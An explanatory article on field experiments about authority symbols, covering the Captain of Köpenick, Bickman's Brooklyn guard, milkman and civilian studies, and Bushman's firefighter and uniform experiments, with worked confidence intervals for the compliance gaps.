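# Field Studies of Authority Symbols: Uniforms, Titles, Official Letters and Claimed Credentials

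## What authority symbols are and how their effect is measured

An authority symbol is a visible, audible or written sign that its bearer holds a position entitled to give instructions, such as a uniform, a badge, a title like "Doctor" or an official letterhead. Psychologists have studied these signs outside the laboratory since the 1960s. In these studies, a stranger in a uniform, a caller with a title or the sender of an official-looking letter asks people to do something, and the researchers count how many comply. The background to this work is Stanley Milgram's laboratory research, in which a man in a lab coat told volunteers to give another person what they took to be painful electric shocks. Field researchers usually ask for much less, and the people they ask have not volunteered for a study.

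Some signs indicate a particular office, such as guard, firefighter or doctor, and so signal role authority. An expensive suit signals status, which is wealth or standing without any office. Role authority and status often occur together, and if an experiment does not separate them, researchers can easily attribute the effect of one to the other.

### The Captain of Köpenick

The most famous case of a uniform worn without real authority comes from Prussia. Hett (2003) reports in *The “Captain of Köpenick” and the Transformation of German Criminal Justice, 1891–1914* that on 16 October 1906 Wilhelm Voigt, a 57-year-old ex-convict, put on a captain's uniform he had assembled from several second-hand shops. He stopped two squads of soldiers returning from guard duty in Berlin and told them he was acting for the kaiser. He took ten of them to the town hall of Köpenick, on the city's outskirts,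 arrested the mayor and other officials, and left with the 3,557 marks and 45 pfennigs in the cash box. Schneider (2022) points out in *The Captain of Köpenick and the Uniform Fantasies of German Militarism* that Voigt had never served in the army.

The people who went along with Voigt had different reasons. A Prussian training manual listed every officer in the army as a private's superior, and a soldier who talked back to one risked arrest, or up to three years in prison if he did it in front of others. Under a royal order of 1855, the police could demand no proof of an officer's rank beyond his uniform. The city treasurer objected until Voigt threatened to arrest him. The mayor, Georg Langerhans, a trained lawyer, asked more than once to see the arrest order, and Voigt answered that the troops were his authorization.

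Langerhans also noticed that the captain's dress broke regulations (Voigt wore a cap because he had not found a helmet that fitted) and told his wife that the man was probably mentally ill. The chief municipal secretary testified that he had suspected either a madman's fixed idea or a small military exercise, but both men went along with the captain.

The mayor's surrender is poor evidence about uniforms, although the Berlin press at the time attributed the whole episode to Voigt's uniform. When Voigt met the soldiers, he had the uniform but no power. Their belief in it gave him command of ten armed men, which was real power. A man in ordinary clothes with ten armed soldiers might have made the mayor surrender too.

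### Symbol, belief and power

An authority symbol, such as a coat, title or letterhead, is distinct from both legitimacy and real power. Legitimacy is the belief of the person being asked that the asker has a right to give the instruction. Real power is the ability or legal right to reward, punish or command that person. A plain-clothes police officer has real power but shows no symbol. When a retired officer with no remaining power wears his old uniform jacket, people may differ on whether he has a right to instruct them.

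The usual psychological account of legitimacy comes from Tyler (2006), in *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation*. It holds that people who find an authority legitimate defer to it because they feel they ought to, not because they fear punishment or hope for reward. Eyal and Fu (2025), in *The Work of Legitimacy*, call this circular because people are supposed to find a system legitimate when they experience it as fair, and "fair" here means hardly more than "legitimate". They also note that the sociologist Max Weber argued that belief in legitimacy keeps a system of rule stable, but then conceded that people may submit from self-interest, weakness, or lack of an acceptable alternative. They ask how an observer could tell which of these was at work. They propose to set aside private belief and study whether a command can withstand challenge, which depends on the officials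 who explain and defend it.

The charge of circularity matters a good deal for a theory of why states last but less for a ten-second encounter on a pavement. The problem of inference applies to both. A count of the people who complied does not show how many of them believed in the authority they obeyed. Langerhans, who complied with a captain he thought insane, would have been counted with everyone else.

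Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), in *Social Influence*, define compliance as acquiescence to a request, where the person recognises that someone is urging them to respond in a certain way. Persuasion, by contrast, changes an opinion. A driver who pulls over for a man in a fluorescent jacket has complied, even if he still thinks he was well under the speed limit. In obedience to a real superior, the two people already stand in a hierarchy before the request, such as private and captain or clerk and manager. Voigt's soldiers thought they were in this position. Most people in the field experiments are not, and have no reason to think they are, which makes their compliance harder to explain.

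### What a uniform can stand for

In 1959 the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven sorted the sources of one person's power over another into five kinds. Cialdini and Goldstein credit them with the first statement of the different routes by which authorities get their way, though later researchers have challenged and extended the list. The five bases are:

- Reward power: the person asked thinks that the asker can give them something they want. An employee stays late for the manager who decides on bonuses.
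- Coercive power: the person asked expects punishment for refusing. A passenger shows a ticket to an inspector who can issue a fine.
- Legitimate power: the person asked accepts that the asker has a right to give the instruction. A theatregoer changes seats when an usher says so, and no thought of penalties comes into it.
- Referent power: the person asked likes or admires the asker and wants to resemble them. A young player copies the team captain's training routine.
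- Expert power: the person asked thinks that the asker knows better. A patient finishes a course of tablets on a pharmacist's advice.

French and Raven defined each of these by what the person being asked perceives. By their definition, a fake ticket inspector has coercive power as long as the passenger believes he can impose a fine. Real power therefore needs a separate term, and a finding that people complied with a stranger who had no real power does not show what they thought he could do to them.

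One symbol can also draw on several bases of power at once. "Doctor" suggests knowledge, and in a hospital it suggests rank as well. Cialdini and Goldstein report that later researchers class expert power as a "soft" tactic, because the influence comes from something in the person, such as credibility, and legitimate power that rests on a hierarchy as a "harsh" one, because the influence comes from an existing social structure. Researchers try to distinguish the bases by varying surveillance, meaning whether the asker stays to see the request carried out. Fear of punishment and hope of reward should both weaken when the asker leaves, while a sense that he had the right to ask should remain.

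In 1972, the sociologists Nathan Joseph and Nicholas Alex offered an explanation in the *American Journal of Sociology* of why clothing can suggest a right to give orders. They argued that organisations use uniforms to mark their boundaries, make members conform and remove conflicts between the different statuses that one member holds. A uniform is an emblem of the group, reveals some statuses and conceals others, certifies legitimacy and suppresses individuality. Taylor (2012), in *What's our uniform?*, summarises the certifying function as a "certificate of legitimacy": a hierarchy confers the uniform, which identifies the wearer as the group's authorised agent, who has mastered its skills and will keep to its norms. In the terms used above, a good uniform also replaces status with role authority. A judge's robe, for example, hides the judge's own taste and class, so onlookers respond to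 the office and hardly at all to the person.

The Prussian order of 1855 made the coat legally sufficient proof that its wearer was an officer. But that proof is reliable only if the issuer controls who gets a uniform, and Voigt was able to buy his. The suppression of individuality may offer some protection, because misconduct in uniform is conspicuous. Taylor's example is that a detective asleep in a car attracts no notice, whereas a uniformed policeman does. This helps against a real officer who misbehaves but does little against an impostor who behaves exactly as an officer should.

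### How a field experiment works

Voigt's success cannot show how much the uniform contributed, since nobody tried the same thing that afternoon in civilian clothes. He also sounded like an officer, and the municipal secretary recalled that he barked at anyone who was slow to obey. His uniform was that of the First Foot Guards, a regiment so close to the monarch that an order from the kaiser seemed plausible. A few years earlier, one criminologist had suggested that the person gives the clothes their character, and not the other way round, which a field experiment can test.

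A confederate, a member of the research team playing a part that the public takes to be real, approaches people in a street, shop or station and makes the same rehearsed request each time. The confederate changes only clothes, wearing either the uniform or ordinary dress, chosen at random or in alternation. An observer some distance away records whether each person complies. Studies by post or telephone vary the letterhead or title instead.

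Random assignment prevents researchers from unintentionally sending out the uniform at the hours when people are most obliging. Alternating the conditions is easier to organise and usually works nearly as well, but the confederate knows which condition comes next and can start to favour friendlier-looking people. A rule such as "every fifth adult walking alone" limits this. The confederate also knows what he is wearing, and nothing fully corrects for that. People stand straighter in uniform and may speak more firmly, so some of the measured effect may come from the confederate's behaviour rather than his clothes. Letters avoid this problem because every word below the letterhead can be identical.

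The choice of comparison matters as much as the assignment. A guard's uniform signals an official position, but it is also neater and more unusual than a pullover, and recognisable as work clothing. Including a second uniform that carries no right to give orders helps separate the effect of authority from the effects of these other features.

The main advantage of a field study over a questionnaire is that the people approached do not know they are being studied. When Voigt's lawyers asked Langerhans why he had not told the captain to go and dress according to regulations, he replied that with six weeks to consider it he perhaps would have. People answering a questionnaire also have time to consider. In *The Social Power of a Uniform* (1974), Leonard Bickman found that people in the street complied more with a guard than with a milkman or a civilian, yet students who filled in questionnaires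 did not credit the guard with more power or legitimacy. Some of the mismatch may arise because students are not a sample of passers-by, but it is still a good reason to distrust what people say they would do for a man in uniform.

This realism leaves researchers with less control. They cannot observe what a passer-by believed, and if they ask him afterwards, they get an explanation composed after the event. Some people mishear the request, and others have just watched someone else comply. The result comes from one street in one city, with one or two confederates whose height, age and manner may have affected it.

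Consent is the harder problem, because people cannot agree to take part in a study they do not know about, and telling them first would change the behaviour being studied. The usual defence is that the request is trivial, the place is public and the researchers record no names. That is reasonable when the request is to pick up litter, but much weaker when it could frighten someone or cost them money. Explaining the study afterwards may undo some of the distress, but not the deception. Cialdini and Goldstein remark that few studies of obedience combine an experimental design with a measure of actual behaviour, and they think ethical limits are the likely cause. One substitute is to ask people to act as they believe a real participant would, but this has most of the same problems as questionnaires. Because researchers can ask strangers only for fairly harmless things, they know mostly about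 compliance with harmless requests.

### The arithmetic

Let $p_1$ be the share of people who comply when the symbol is present and $p_0$ the share who comply without it. The compliance gap is $p_1 - p_0$, in percentage points. The ratio of rates is $p_1/p_0$.

Suppose that 40 of 50 people (80%) comply with a man in a guard's uniform, and 20 of 50 (40%) comply when he wears a pullover. The gap is 40 percentage points and the ratio is 2. A rise from 2% to 4% also has a ratio of 2, but only two more people in every hundred comply. The ratio can therefore make an effect look large when few people comply. When the request is easy, the gap can make the effect look small. If 80% comply with anybody, the gap cannot exceed 20 points, however impressive the uniform. Both figures are useful, along with the two compliance rates used to calculate them.

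Either figure could owe something to luck. If $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of people asked in each condition, the approximate 95% interval for the gap is

$$(p_1 - p_0) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0}}$$

Each fraction under the root measures how much one of the two rates would vary if the researchers repeated the study with new people. The square root of the sum of the fractions is the standard error of the difference. The factor is 1.96 because 95% of the area under a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. Over many repetitions, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true difference.

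In the invented example the standard error is $\sqrt{0.0032 + 0.0048} \approx 0.089$, so the interval runs from about 22 to 58 points. The uniform clearly had an effect, but it could be moderate or very large. With 20 people in each condition and the same two rates, the interval widens to roughly 12 to 68. To estimate the difference to within 10 points either way when the rates are near one half, researchers need almost 200 people per condition.

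The formula is an approximation, and it is inaccurate for small samples with rates near 0% or 100%. If all 20 people comply with the guard, the first fraction is zero, which wrongly implies that the compliance rate in the whole population is known exactly. A common correction is to add one imaginary complier and one imaginary refuser to each group before calculating.

The formula also assumes that each person's response is independent of everyone else's, which is often untrue in field experiments. A confederate can't easily change clothes between one pedestrian and the next, so he usually wears the same outfit for a block of people. The weather, the time of day and his mood are similar throughout a block, which can make the responses correlated. The standard correction multiplies the variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of people in a block and $\rho$ is the correlation between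 their responses. With blocks of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the variance nearly doubles, and the interval in the example widens to about 16 to 64 points.

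## Bickman's guard, milkman and civilian in Brooklyn

Leonard Bickman tested whether a uniform gives its wearer power over strangers. In his first experiment, men from the research team stopped 153 adult pedestrians in Brooklyn, New York, and told each of them to do one small thing. The man giving the order was dressed as a guard, a milkman or a civilian. None of the men had any real power over the pedestrians, and even a real security guard would have had little on a public pavement.

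In a second experiment, Bickman varied whether the guard stayed to watch, then gave questionnaires to students. He concluded that the guard's power most likely came from legitimacy. The evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence that people obeyed the guard, which is fairly good despite the small samples.

### The outfits and the requests

According to Bonsor's *Situational Factors Research (OCR GCSE Psychology)*, a set of revision notes for schools, the civilian wore a sports jacket and tie, the milkman wore white and carried milk bottles, and the guard wore a police-style uniform with a badge and insignia but no gun. Johnson, in *The psychological influence of the police uniform*, adds that the guard's uniform was grey. Four men of similar build played the parts. According to Vaia's *Bickman Obedience Study*, a page on a study-help website, the experimenter repeated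 each request in all three outfits. If one man had always played the guard, nobody could tell whether people were responding to his uniform or his manner.

The milkman is the best idea in the design because his uniform is as recognisable as the guard's but gives him no right to tell people what to do.

Accounts of the civilian's clothes differ. Johnson describes him in casual street clothes, while Vaia calls his clothing smart, which fits the jacket and tie. If he wore a jacket and tie, he probably had at least as much status as the guard, so better dress cannot explain why people were more likely to obey the guard.

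Each pedestrian met one man in one outfit and heard one of three requests:

- **The paper bag.** The confederate told an approaching pedestrian, "Pick up this bag for me". If necessary, he explained that he had a bad back.
- **The dime.** He pointed to a man standing by a parking meter fifty feet away, who was also a confederate. This man, he said, was "overparked but doesn't have any change", and he finished with "Give him a dime!" His follow-up was that he had no change himself.
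- **The bus stop.** He told someone waiting alone that it was against the law to stand there and that they should wait on the other side of the pole. He pointed to a "No standing" sign, which was really meant for drivers. The follow-up was that this was a new law, and that the bus would not pick them up unless they moved.

The follow-ups come from Vaia, and the words about the bag and the law come from Bonsor. The wording of the dime request comes from Robert Cialdini's *Influence*, a popular book on persuasion. Bonsor gives a milder version ("Give this person a dime for the parking meter"), so at least one of the two writers was paraphrasing, and the other two requests may not be word for word either. Brad Bushman later reused the parking-meter request in experiments with a firefighter's uniform.

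These follow-ups make the results harder to interpret, since people may have complied because of the reason and not the order. Someone who picks up a bag for a man with a bad back may be acting out of kindness, and someone at the bus stop may move to avoid missing the bus. The men gave the same reasons in all three outfits, so the reasons alone cannot explain a difference between guard and civilian. But people may find a reason more convincing when a guard gives it, especially when the reason is a new law.

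Vaia reports that anyone who looked for change counted as complying with the dime request, even if they found none. This is sensible, since a person without a dime cannot give one away, but it means the compliance rate can include people who gave no money.

### How many complied

Bickman's abstract in *The Social Power of a Uniform* contains no percentages. The fullest set is the one that Vaia gives:

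| Request | Civilian | Milkman | Guard | Guard minus civilian | Guard minus milkman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the bag | 36% | 64% | 82% | 46 points | 18 points |
| Give a dime | 33% | 57% | 89% | 56 points | 32 points |
| Move at the bus stop | 20% | 21% | 56% | 36 points | 35 points |

The guard got the highest compliance with every request. His lead over the civilian in percentage points was largest for the dime and smallest at the bus stop. The ratio of their compliance rates was highest at the bus stop, where 56% obeyed the guard and 20% obeyed the civilian. That ratio was 2.8, compared with 2.7 for the dime and 2.3 for the bag.

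Vaia and Bonsor both report no significant difference between the milkman and the civilian, but the milkman's compliance rate was 28 points higher for the bag and 24 points higher for the dime. Averaged over the three requests, compliance was 47% for the milkman and 30% for the civilian. If each group had about 17 people, the 95% interval for that average difference runs from roughly 0 to 35 points. The experiment was therefore too small to show whether the milkman's uniform had no effect or a substantial one.

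If the milkman did have an advantage, it probably had little to do with authority. A man carrying milk bottles has an obvious reason to want someone else to pick up a bag. A man at work in a familiar trade may also look more honest than a stranger in a jacket who demands money for his friend. At the bus stop, where the request was supposedly a matter of law, the milkman did no better than the civilian. These results would make sense if the guard succeeded with the bag and the dime partly because he looked like a man at work, and at the bus stop because of his official role. Chance can also easily produce this pattern in groups of this size.

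### Conflicting figures for the dime

Sources give two different pairs of percentages for the dime request. Coglode's *We have a strong tendency to comply with those in charge* reports 89% for the guard and 33% for the civilian, and links these figures to the 153 pedestrians. They match the table above, so they come from the first experiment. Cialdini reports 92% and 42%. He describes a requester who turned a corner after speaking and was out of sight by the time the pedestrian reached the meter. This matches the second experiment, in which Bickman varied surveillance.

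The arithmetic also suggests that the 92% and 42% figures come from the second experiment, which had 48 people in four groups, or 12 in each if the groups were equal. Eleven out of 12 is 92%, and five out of 12 is 42%. These percentages may describe only the people whom the requester left alone, but they could also include the people he watched, because 22 out of 24 and 10 out of 24 round to the same figures.

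Put This On's *The Roots And Perception Of Police Uniforms* (2020) gives a third set of figures, in which 38% obeyed the guard, 19% the man in a sports coat and tie, and 14% the milkman. These cannot be averages of the rates in the table, because 38% is below the guard's lowest rate there and the milkman comes last here. The lower figures may count only people who complied at once, before the follow-up, but that is a guess. The guard did best in all three sets, and in this one his rate was twice the civilian's.

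### How uncertain the gap is

If 153 people were spread evenly over nine combinations of outfit and request, each combination had 17. For the dime request, the guard's rate was 0.89 and the civilian's was 0.33, so the approximate 95% interval is

$$(0.89 - 0.33) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.89 \times 0.11}{17} + \frac{0.33 \times 0.67}{17}}$$

The two fractions are about 0.0058 and 0.0130. Their sum is 0.0188, and its square root is 0.137. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.27, so the gap is 56 percentage points plus or minus 27, or roughly 29 to 83.

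The same calculation gives intervals of about 17 to 75 points for the bag and 6 to 66 for the bus stop. All three intervals exclude zero. Averaging the three requests gives a narrower interval of about 29 to 63 points, the best single estimate of how much the guard's uniform added over ordinary clothes. The guard's average advantage over the milkman was 28 points, with an interval of about 11 to 45.

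However, the groups cannot have been equal. With 17 people in each, only one of the nine percentages in the table is possible, the 82% for the guard and the bag. Fifteen compliers out of 17 would be 88%, whereas 16 out of 18 gives the table's 89%, and six out of 18 gives its 33%. The milkman's three rates all fit groups of 14. Group sizes between 14 and 24 can reproduce all nine percentages and add up to 153, so the table is arithmetically possible. With 18 people in each of the two dime groups, the margin of error is 26 points instead of 27, which hardly matters.

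A bigger worry is that the responses may not have been independent, for instance if one of the men was more persuasive than the others and played the guard more often. The men also chose whom to stop from the people who happened to be passing, which Bonsor describes as an opportunity sample. A gap of 46 points, averaged over three requests, is probably too large for such problems to explain, but the 28-point advantage over the milkman is less certain.

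### The guard walks away

For the second experiment, Bickman kept the dime request, dropped the milkman and moved to a different part of Brooklyn. Bonsor gives the average age of the 48 pedestrians as 46. After giving the order, the guard or civilian stayed close by in half of the encounters and in the rest walked away before the pedestrian acted, leaving the pedestrian with only the man at the meter.

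The guard again got more compliance than the civilian. According to the abstract of Bickman's *The Social Power of a Uniform*, surveillance did not affect the guard's power. If Cialdini's figures of 92% for the guard and 42% for the civilian describe the people left alone, the gap without surveillance was 50 points. Correcting for small samples lowers the gap to 43 points, with an interval of about 11 to 75.

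Bickman's failure to find an effect of surveillance is weak evidence that there was none. If about 90% complied with the guard whether he stayed or left, then with 12 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 24 points either way. Bickman could therefore have missed a drop of 20 points when the guard left. A later experiment in a zoo produced a different result on whether the uniform wearer's absence matters.

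The level of compliance after the guard had gone is stronger evidence. Eleven out of 12 people went over to a stranger and offered him money when the guard was out of sight, so most of them cannot have needed the guard to watch. Even the lower end of the corrected interval for that rate is about 67%.

### From elimination to legitimacy

Bickman attributes the guard's influence to legitimacy by ruling out the other four of French and Raven's bases of power. Compliance did not depend on the guard being there to see it, so reward and coercion cannot explain it. Passers-by have no particular reason to admire a guard they have never met, which rules out referent power, and they need no expert advice to give away ten cents, which rules out expert power.

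The argument against coercion is reasonable but incomplete. The guard had only turned a corner, so a pedestrian who ignored him might have expected to run into him a minute later, and the man at the meter could have complained to him. People who take a uniform to represent a police force may also worry about other officers. The guard's departure therefore reduced the chance of punishment but did not remove it. Coercion is still an unlikely main reason for compliance, since it is hard to imagine a penalty for keeping a dime, but the experiment was too small to show that coercion contributed nothing.

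Expertise is hard to rule out as an explanation for the guard's influence. The pedestrian had to decide whether the man at the meter really needed a dime or whether two strangers were running a small swindle. A guard's uniform makes the need more believable because people expect guards to be honest and to know what is going on in the street. Someone could give the dime for that reason without thinking that the guard had any right to demand it. This explanation resembles expert power, though it depends more on trust than on skill. Like legitimacy, it predicts that compliance will continue after the guard leaves, so the surveillance test cannot distinguish the two. The problem is worse at the bus stop, where a guard might well know about a new rule that a milkman has not heard of.

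Pedestrians may also have obeyed the guard out of habit. Cialdini treats clothing as a trigger for mechanical compliance, in which people defer to a uniform without considering whether its wearer has authority over the matter. If he is right, the pedestrians may have obeyed without any belief that the guard had a right to give the order. A habit of obeying uniforms would also persist after the guard left, for the few seconds it takes to walk fifty feet. French and Raven's list has no obvious place for habit, so ruling out the other items on the list does not show that legitimacy explains the compliance.

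The conclusion also can't safely be extended to the whole study, because Bickman varied surveillance only for the dime request. Nobody knows how many people would have moved at the bus stop, or picked up the bag, if the guard had walked away. Someone who refuses to move while a uniformed man stands there talking about the law has a more obvious reason to be afraid than someone who refuses to hand over a coin.

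The first experiment allows a rough check that doesn't depend on ruling out other explanations. If pedestrians obeyed because they thought the guard had a right to give the order, his advantage should be largest when the order fits his job. Telling people where they may stand fits it best, and telling them to give money to a stranger hardly fits it. The guard's advantage over the milkman was largest at the bus stop (35 points, against 32 for the dime and 18 for the bag), but his advantage over the civilian was smallest there. The intervals around these differences are too wide for either pattern to mean much. A proper test would have the same guard give some orders that belong to his job and some that plainly don't, and would need several times as many people.

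### What students thought they would do

Bickman then tried to measure legitimacy directly. Bonsor reports that in Bickman's first questionnaire study, students read descriptions of 29 situations, including the three from the street, and judged the guard, milkman and civilian in them. They did not rate the guard as significantly more legitimate than the other two, but they did regard some of the new situations as more legitimate than the three from Brooklyn.

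For the other questionnaire, 189 students at Smith College predicted what they and other people would do in response to the three requests. Vaia reports that they expected the bag to get more compliance than the dime or the bus stop, and that they did not think the uniform would affect them. They were wrong about the uniform but about right on the requests. In the street, the bag got the most compliance for the civilian and the milkman, and was a close second to the dime for the guard.

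Cialdini reports that students predicted 50% of people would comply with the man in street clothes and 63% with the guard. He gives the actual rates as 42% and 92%. The students therefore expected a gap of 13 percentage points, while Bickman found a gap of 50.

Cialdini adds that the students guessed the civilian's rate quite accurately. This is too generous, because if the 42% comes from 12 people, the corrected interval around it runs from about 17% to 69%, and many guesses would have looked accurate. The students' guess is also 17 points higher than the 33% from the first experiment. They may have overestimated how helpful people are to an ordinary stranger while underestimating how helpful they are to a guard. The evidence for the underestimate is stronger, because the guard's rate for the dime was about 90% in both experiments, well above the students' guess of 63%.

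The questionnaire results fit poorly with Bickman's argument. He had attributed the guard's influence to legitimacy after ruling out other explanations, but people did not report it when he asked them about it. If people obey a guard because they believe he has a right to give orders, their answers to questions about guards should show some sign of that belief.

One defence is that Bickman questioned the wrong people. Smith is a women's college, and its students were presumably much younger than the pedestrians in the second experiment, so they may have thought less of guards than a 46-year-old in Brooklyn did. Bickman could have tested this possibility by questioning passers-by on the same streets. But it would be a strange defence to rely on, because it would mean that the only direct evidence about legitimacy doesn't apply to the pedestrians.

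A better defence is that the questionnaire was a poor instrument. The students also did not credit the guard with more power than the milkman or civilian, and they predicted only a small part of the difference that his uniform made. Since they missed most of the effect, their answers are unlikely to identify its cause. If those answers count against legitimacy, they also count against fear of the guard, since someone who feared him would presumably have credited him with more power. So the answers give legitimacy no support, but they do not favour a rival explanation either.

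The students may also have been correct about the question they answered. A guard has no more right than a milkman to make a passer-by pay for a stranger's parking, as anyone can see with a little thought. But the pedestrians had only a moment to decide, with a man waiting for them to act. Perhaps they had a vague sense that people should listen to guards, and did not ask whether this guard had the right to give this particular order. That vague sense could count as legitimacy under a looser definition, but this reference requires a belief about the particular instruction, and Bickman did not show that his pedestrians had one.

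### A guard who looked like a policeman

Another difficulty is that many pedestrians may have mistaken the guard for a police officer. The paper *Students Wearing Police Uniforms Exhibit Biased Attention toward Individuals Wearing Hoodies* describes Bickman's experimenter as dressed like a police officer. Put This On describes the uniform as resembling a police officer's or a security guard's, and Coglode calls the experimenter a police officer. If people who write about the experiment confuse the two, a pedestrian with only a few seconds to look probably did too.

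Whether pedestrians took the confederate for a security guard or a policeman matters because the two have different powers. A guard protects somebody's property and has little say over people on the pavement outside it, while the police can stop, fine and arrest people. The confederate could do none of this, but a pedestrian who took him for a policeman would have had good reason to think he could. If pedestrians made that mistake, the first experiment would show what people do for a man they believe has legal power over them, which is closer to ordinary obedience than to deference towards a stranger in work clothes.

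The missing gun may have given the guard away to some people, but it cannot have been a reliable sign. Johnson describes another study in which drivers committed far fewer turning violations when a person in a police-style uniform stood near the corner. That uniform had no weapons and, unlike the one Bickman's guard wore, no badge, and it did not belong to any local police department. Drivers seem to have responded to its general look.

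It would have helped to test a fourth outfit that marked the man as a guard but couldn't be mistaken for a police uniform, such as a blazer with a company's name on it. If people had complied with him as often as they did with the man in the grey uniform, the role of guard would have been enough to produce that compliance. Without that comparison, the safest description of the result is that people complied with a man who looked official in a way that suggested law enforcement.

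### Other limits

The experiments took place in one American city, and everyone giving orders was male. Vaia adds that they were young and white. A woman in the same grey uniform might have done better or worse, and so might a black man, particularly if pedestrians thought he was a policeman, but Bickman's data give no basis for predicting either result.

Bickman's results are also more than fifty years old. Damon, in *Dressed to Influence*, modeled a later study on Bickman's experiment and two of Bushman's, and found that participants followed directions more accurately when the experimenter dressed casually. Damon suggests that people may have become more accepting of casual dress since the earlier work, or that formal clothes may make participants anxious, so that they make more mistakes. The study is weak evidence against Bickman, because professional dress signals status more than an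 official position, and following directions accurately is different from agreeing to follow them. But it does suggest that the Brooklyn numbers may not be the same today.

The requests asked pedestrians only to give a dime, take a few steps or bend down, and for most people refusing a man in uniform would have been more unpleasant than obeying him. The uniform may only have had to add a little pressure to a decision that was already close. If so, its effect should shrink as requests become more demanding, because more people would find obeying worse than an awkward refusal. Bickman's three requests are too similar in how much they demand to test this. The guard's 89% is for a dime, and it would be a mistake to apply it to a request for twenty dollars or for the pedestrian's name and address.

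## Firefighter's uniform, business suit and shabby clothes

Bickman did not compare a man who looked prosperous with one who looked poor, so his experiments could not show whether people obey a uniform because it signals an official role or because it raises the wearer's social status, as an expensive suit might. If status explains why people obeyed the guard, they should obey a man in a business suit nearly as often.

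The psychologist Brad Bushman tested whether a uniform's effect is due to status alone in two experiments, published in 1984 and 1988. In both, people complied far more with a person in uniform than with one in business dress, and business dress did about as well as shabby clothes. These results are fairly good evidence that status alone doesn't explain the effect, at least for the one request he used.

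### The firefighter

Wilson (2017), in a magazine column on psychology, describes the first experiment. A man ordered pedestrians to hand a dime to a driver at a parking meter, as Bickman's guard had done. He gave the order dressed as a firefighter, in a medium-blue shirt and dark-blue trousers, with the local fire station's badge on his shirt and hat. He also gave it in a crisp business suit, and unshaven in greasy overalls and sports shoes with holes in them. According to the student blog post *you are what you wear* (Chan, 2014), one man played all three parts.

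Of the 150 pedestrians, 82% complied with the firefighter, 50% with the man in the suit and 45% with the man in overalls. The groups probably had 51, 50 and 49 people, because those sizes reproduce all three rates. With those sizes, the firefighter's lead of 32 percentage points over the suit has a 95% interval of about 15 to 50, and the suit's lead of 5 points over the overalls has an interval of about −15 to 25. Bushman could therefore have missed a moderate effect of the suit in either direction.

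Firefighters can order people out of a burning building, but they have no authority over parking meters or a stranger's small change. This makes the result more interesting than Bickman's, because if people complied only when they believed the man had a right to give this particular order, a firefighter should have had little advantage.

That argument assumes that pedestrians recognised the man as a firefighter. In a blue shirt with a badge, he could have passed for a policeman as easily as Bickman's guard could, and the police deal with parking. Some people may also have trusted that he, like the guard, was not running a swindle.

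Chan reports no significant difference in compliance between men and women, but people over 30 complied significantly more often than people aged 16 to 30. People also complied faster with the firefighter. About 85% of those who complied with him did so within 30 seconds, compared with roughly a quarter of those who complied with the man in the suit or in overalls.

The design has two weak points. The driver at the meter was Bushman himself, then 23, who knew what the experiment was about and may have looked more hopeful of getting a coin when the firefighter was speaking. Also, the man giving the orders could not switch between clean-shaven and unshaven from one pedestrian to the next, so the overalls trials probably came in blocks, perhaps on separate days, which makes the intervals above somewhat too narrow. Neither problem seems large enough to produce a 32-point gap.

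### The woman with the unfamiliar patch

In the second experiment, Bushman had a woman give the order. Propaganda for Change's *The Power of Uniforms!!* (2014), another student post, reports that it took place in St. Louis, Missouri, again with 150 pedestrians. Each pedestrian was alone and had not seen the previous encounter. The woman pointed to a driver beside an expired meter and told the pedestrian to give him a nickel, while two observers discreetly recorded what happened.

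The woman in Bushman's study wore business clothes in one condition, an old yellow T-shirt and brown trousers in another, and a dark blue, vaguely military uniform in a third. The uniform had a sleeve patch that read "Manchester Explorer". Manchester is a suburb of St. Louis, and "Explorer" probably referred to a youth programme. Wilson suspects that Bushman could not have dressed a woman as a firefighter at the time.

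Compliance was 72% with the uniform, 48% with the business clothes and 52% with the T-shirt. With 50 people in each group, the 24-point difference between the uniform and the business clothes has a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 43 points. Wilson and the student posts contain no information on whether men and women responded differently to her, so the evidence that they respond alike comes only from the first experiment.

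The odd uniform helps to answer an objection to the first study, that people may do a firefighter a small favour out of admiration, which French and Raven would call referent power. Few people can have had warm feelings about a Manchester Explorer, yet she still had a clear advantage. A firefighter's uniform does evidently have an appeal besides authority. Wilson describes a later experiment by the French psychologist Nicolas Guéguen, in which a man smiled at women he did not know but gave no orders. On the street, 85% smiled back when he was dressed as a firefighter, compared with no more than a quarter when he wore ordinary clothes.

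Her success also makes it harder to say what role authority is. Propaganda for Change's *Uniforms* (2014), a third student post, suggests that pedestrians complied because her uniform certified her legitimacy. But most pedestrians could not have named her office or said what it entitled her to do, so it is unclear what the uniform certified. They seem to have responded to her looking official in general. Bushman had no equivalent of Bickman's milkman, so he could not show how much of her advantage came from wearing any uniform.

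Combining the two experiments gives a better estimate of the effect of status. When the person asking wore business dress, 49% of about 100 people complied, compared with 48% of about 100 when the person asking wore shabby clothes. The interval for that difference is about −13 to 14 points. Across the two uniforms, 77% complied, which is 28 points more than for business dress, with an interval of about 15 to 41 points.

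The choice of request may have weakened the suit's effect, however. A man who looks rich and orders a stranger to hand over a dime gives the stranger reason to wonder why he doesn't pay it himself. Status might matter more when the request makes sense coming from a wealthy person, such as an invitation to discuss an investment.

### Why people said they did it

Bushman's team asked the people who complied why they did so, and classified their answers as altruism, compliance, unquestioned obedience or ambiguous. According to Wilson, a common reason for obeying the man in uniform was "because he told me to". The student posts give the share of compliers whose answers were classified as unquestioned obedience. The last column of the table converts this into a share of everyone who heard the order.

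| Experiment | Clothing | Complied | Compliers giving unquestioned obedience as the reason | The same people as a share of everyone asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Firefighter | 82% | 64% | 53% |
| 1984 | Business suit | 50% | 48% | 24% |
| 1984 | Shabby clothes | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| 1988 | Uniform | 72% | 72% | 52% |
| 1988 | Business dress | 48% | 62.5% | 30% |
| 1988 | Shabby clothes | 52% | 27% | 14% |

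In both experiments, people who said they had simply obeyed accounted for most of the uniform's lead over business dress (29 of the 32 points in 1984 and 22 of the 24 in 1988).

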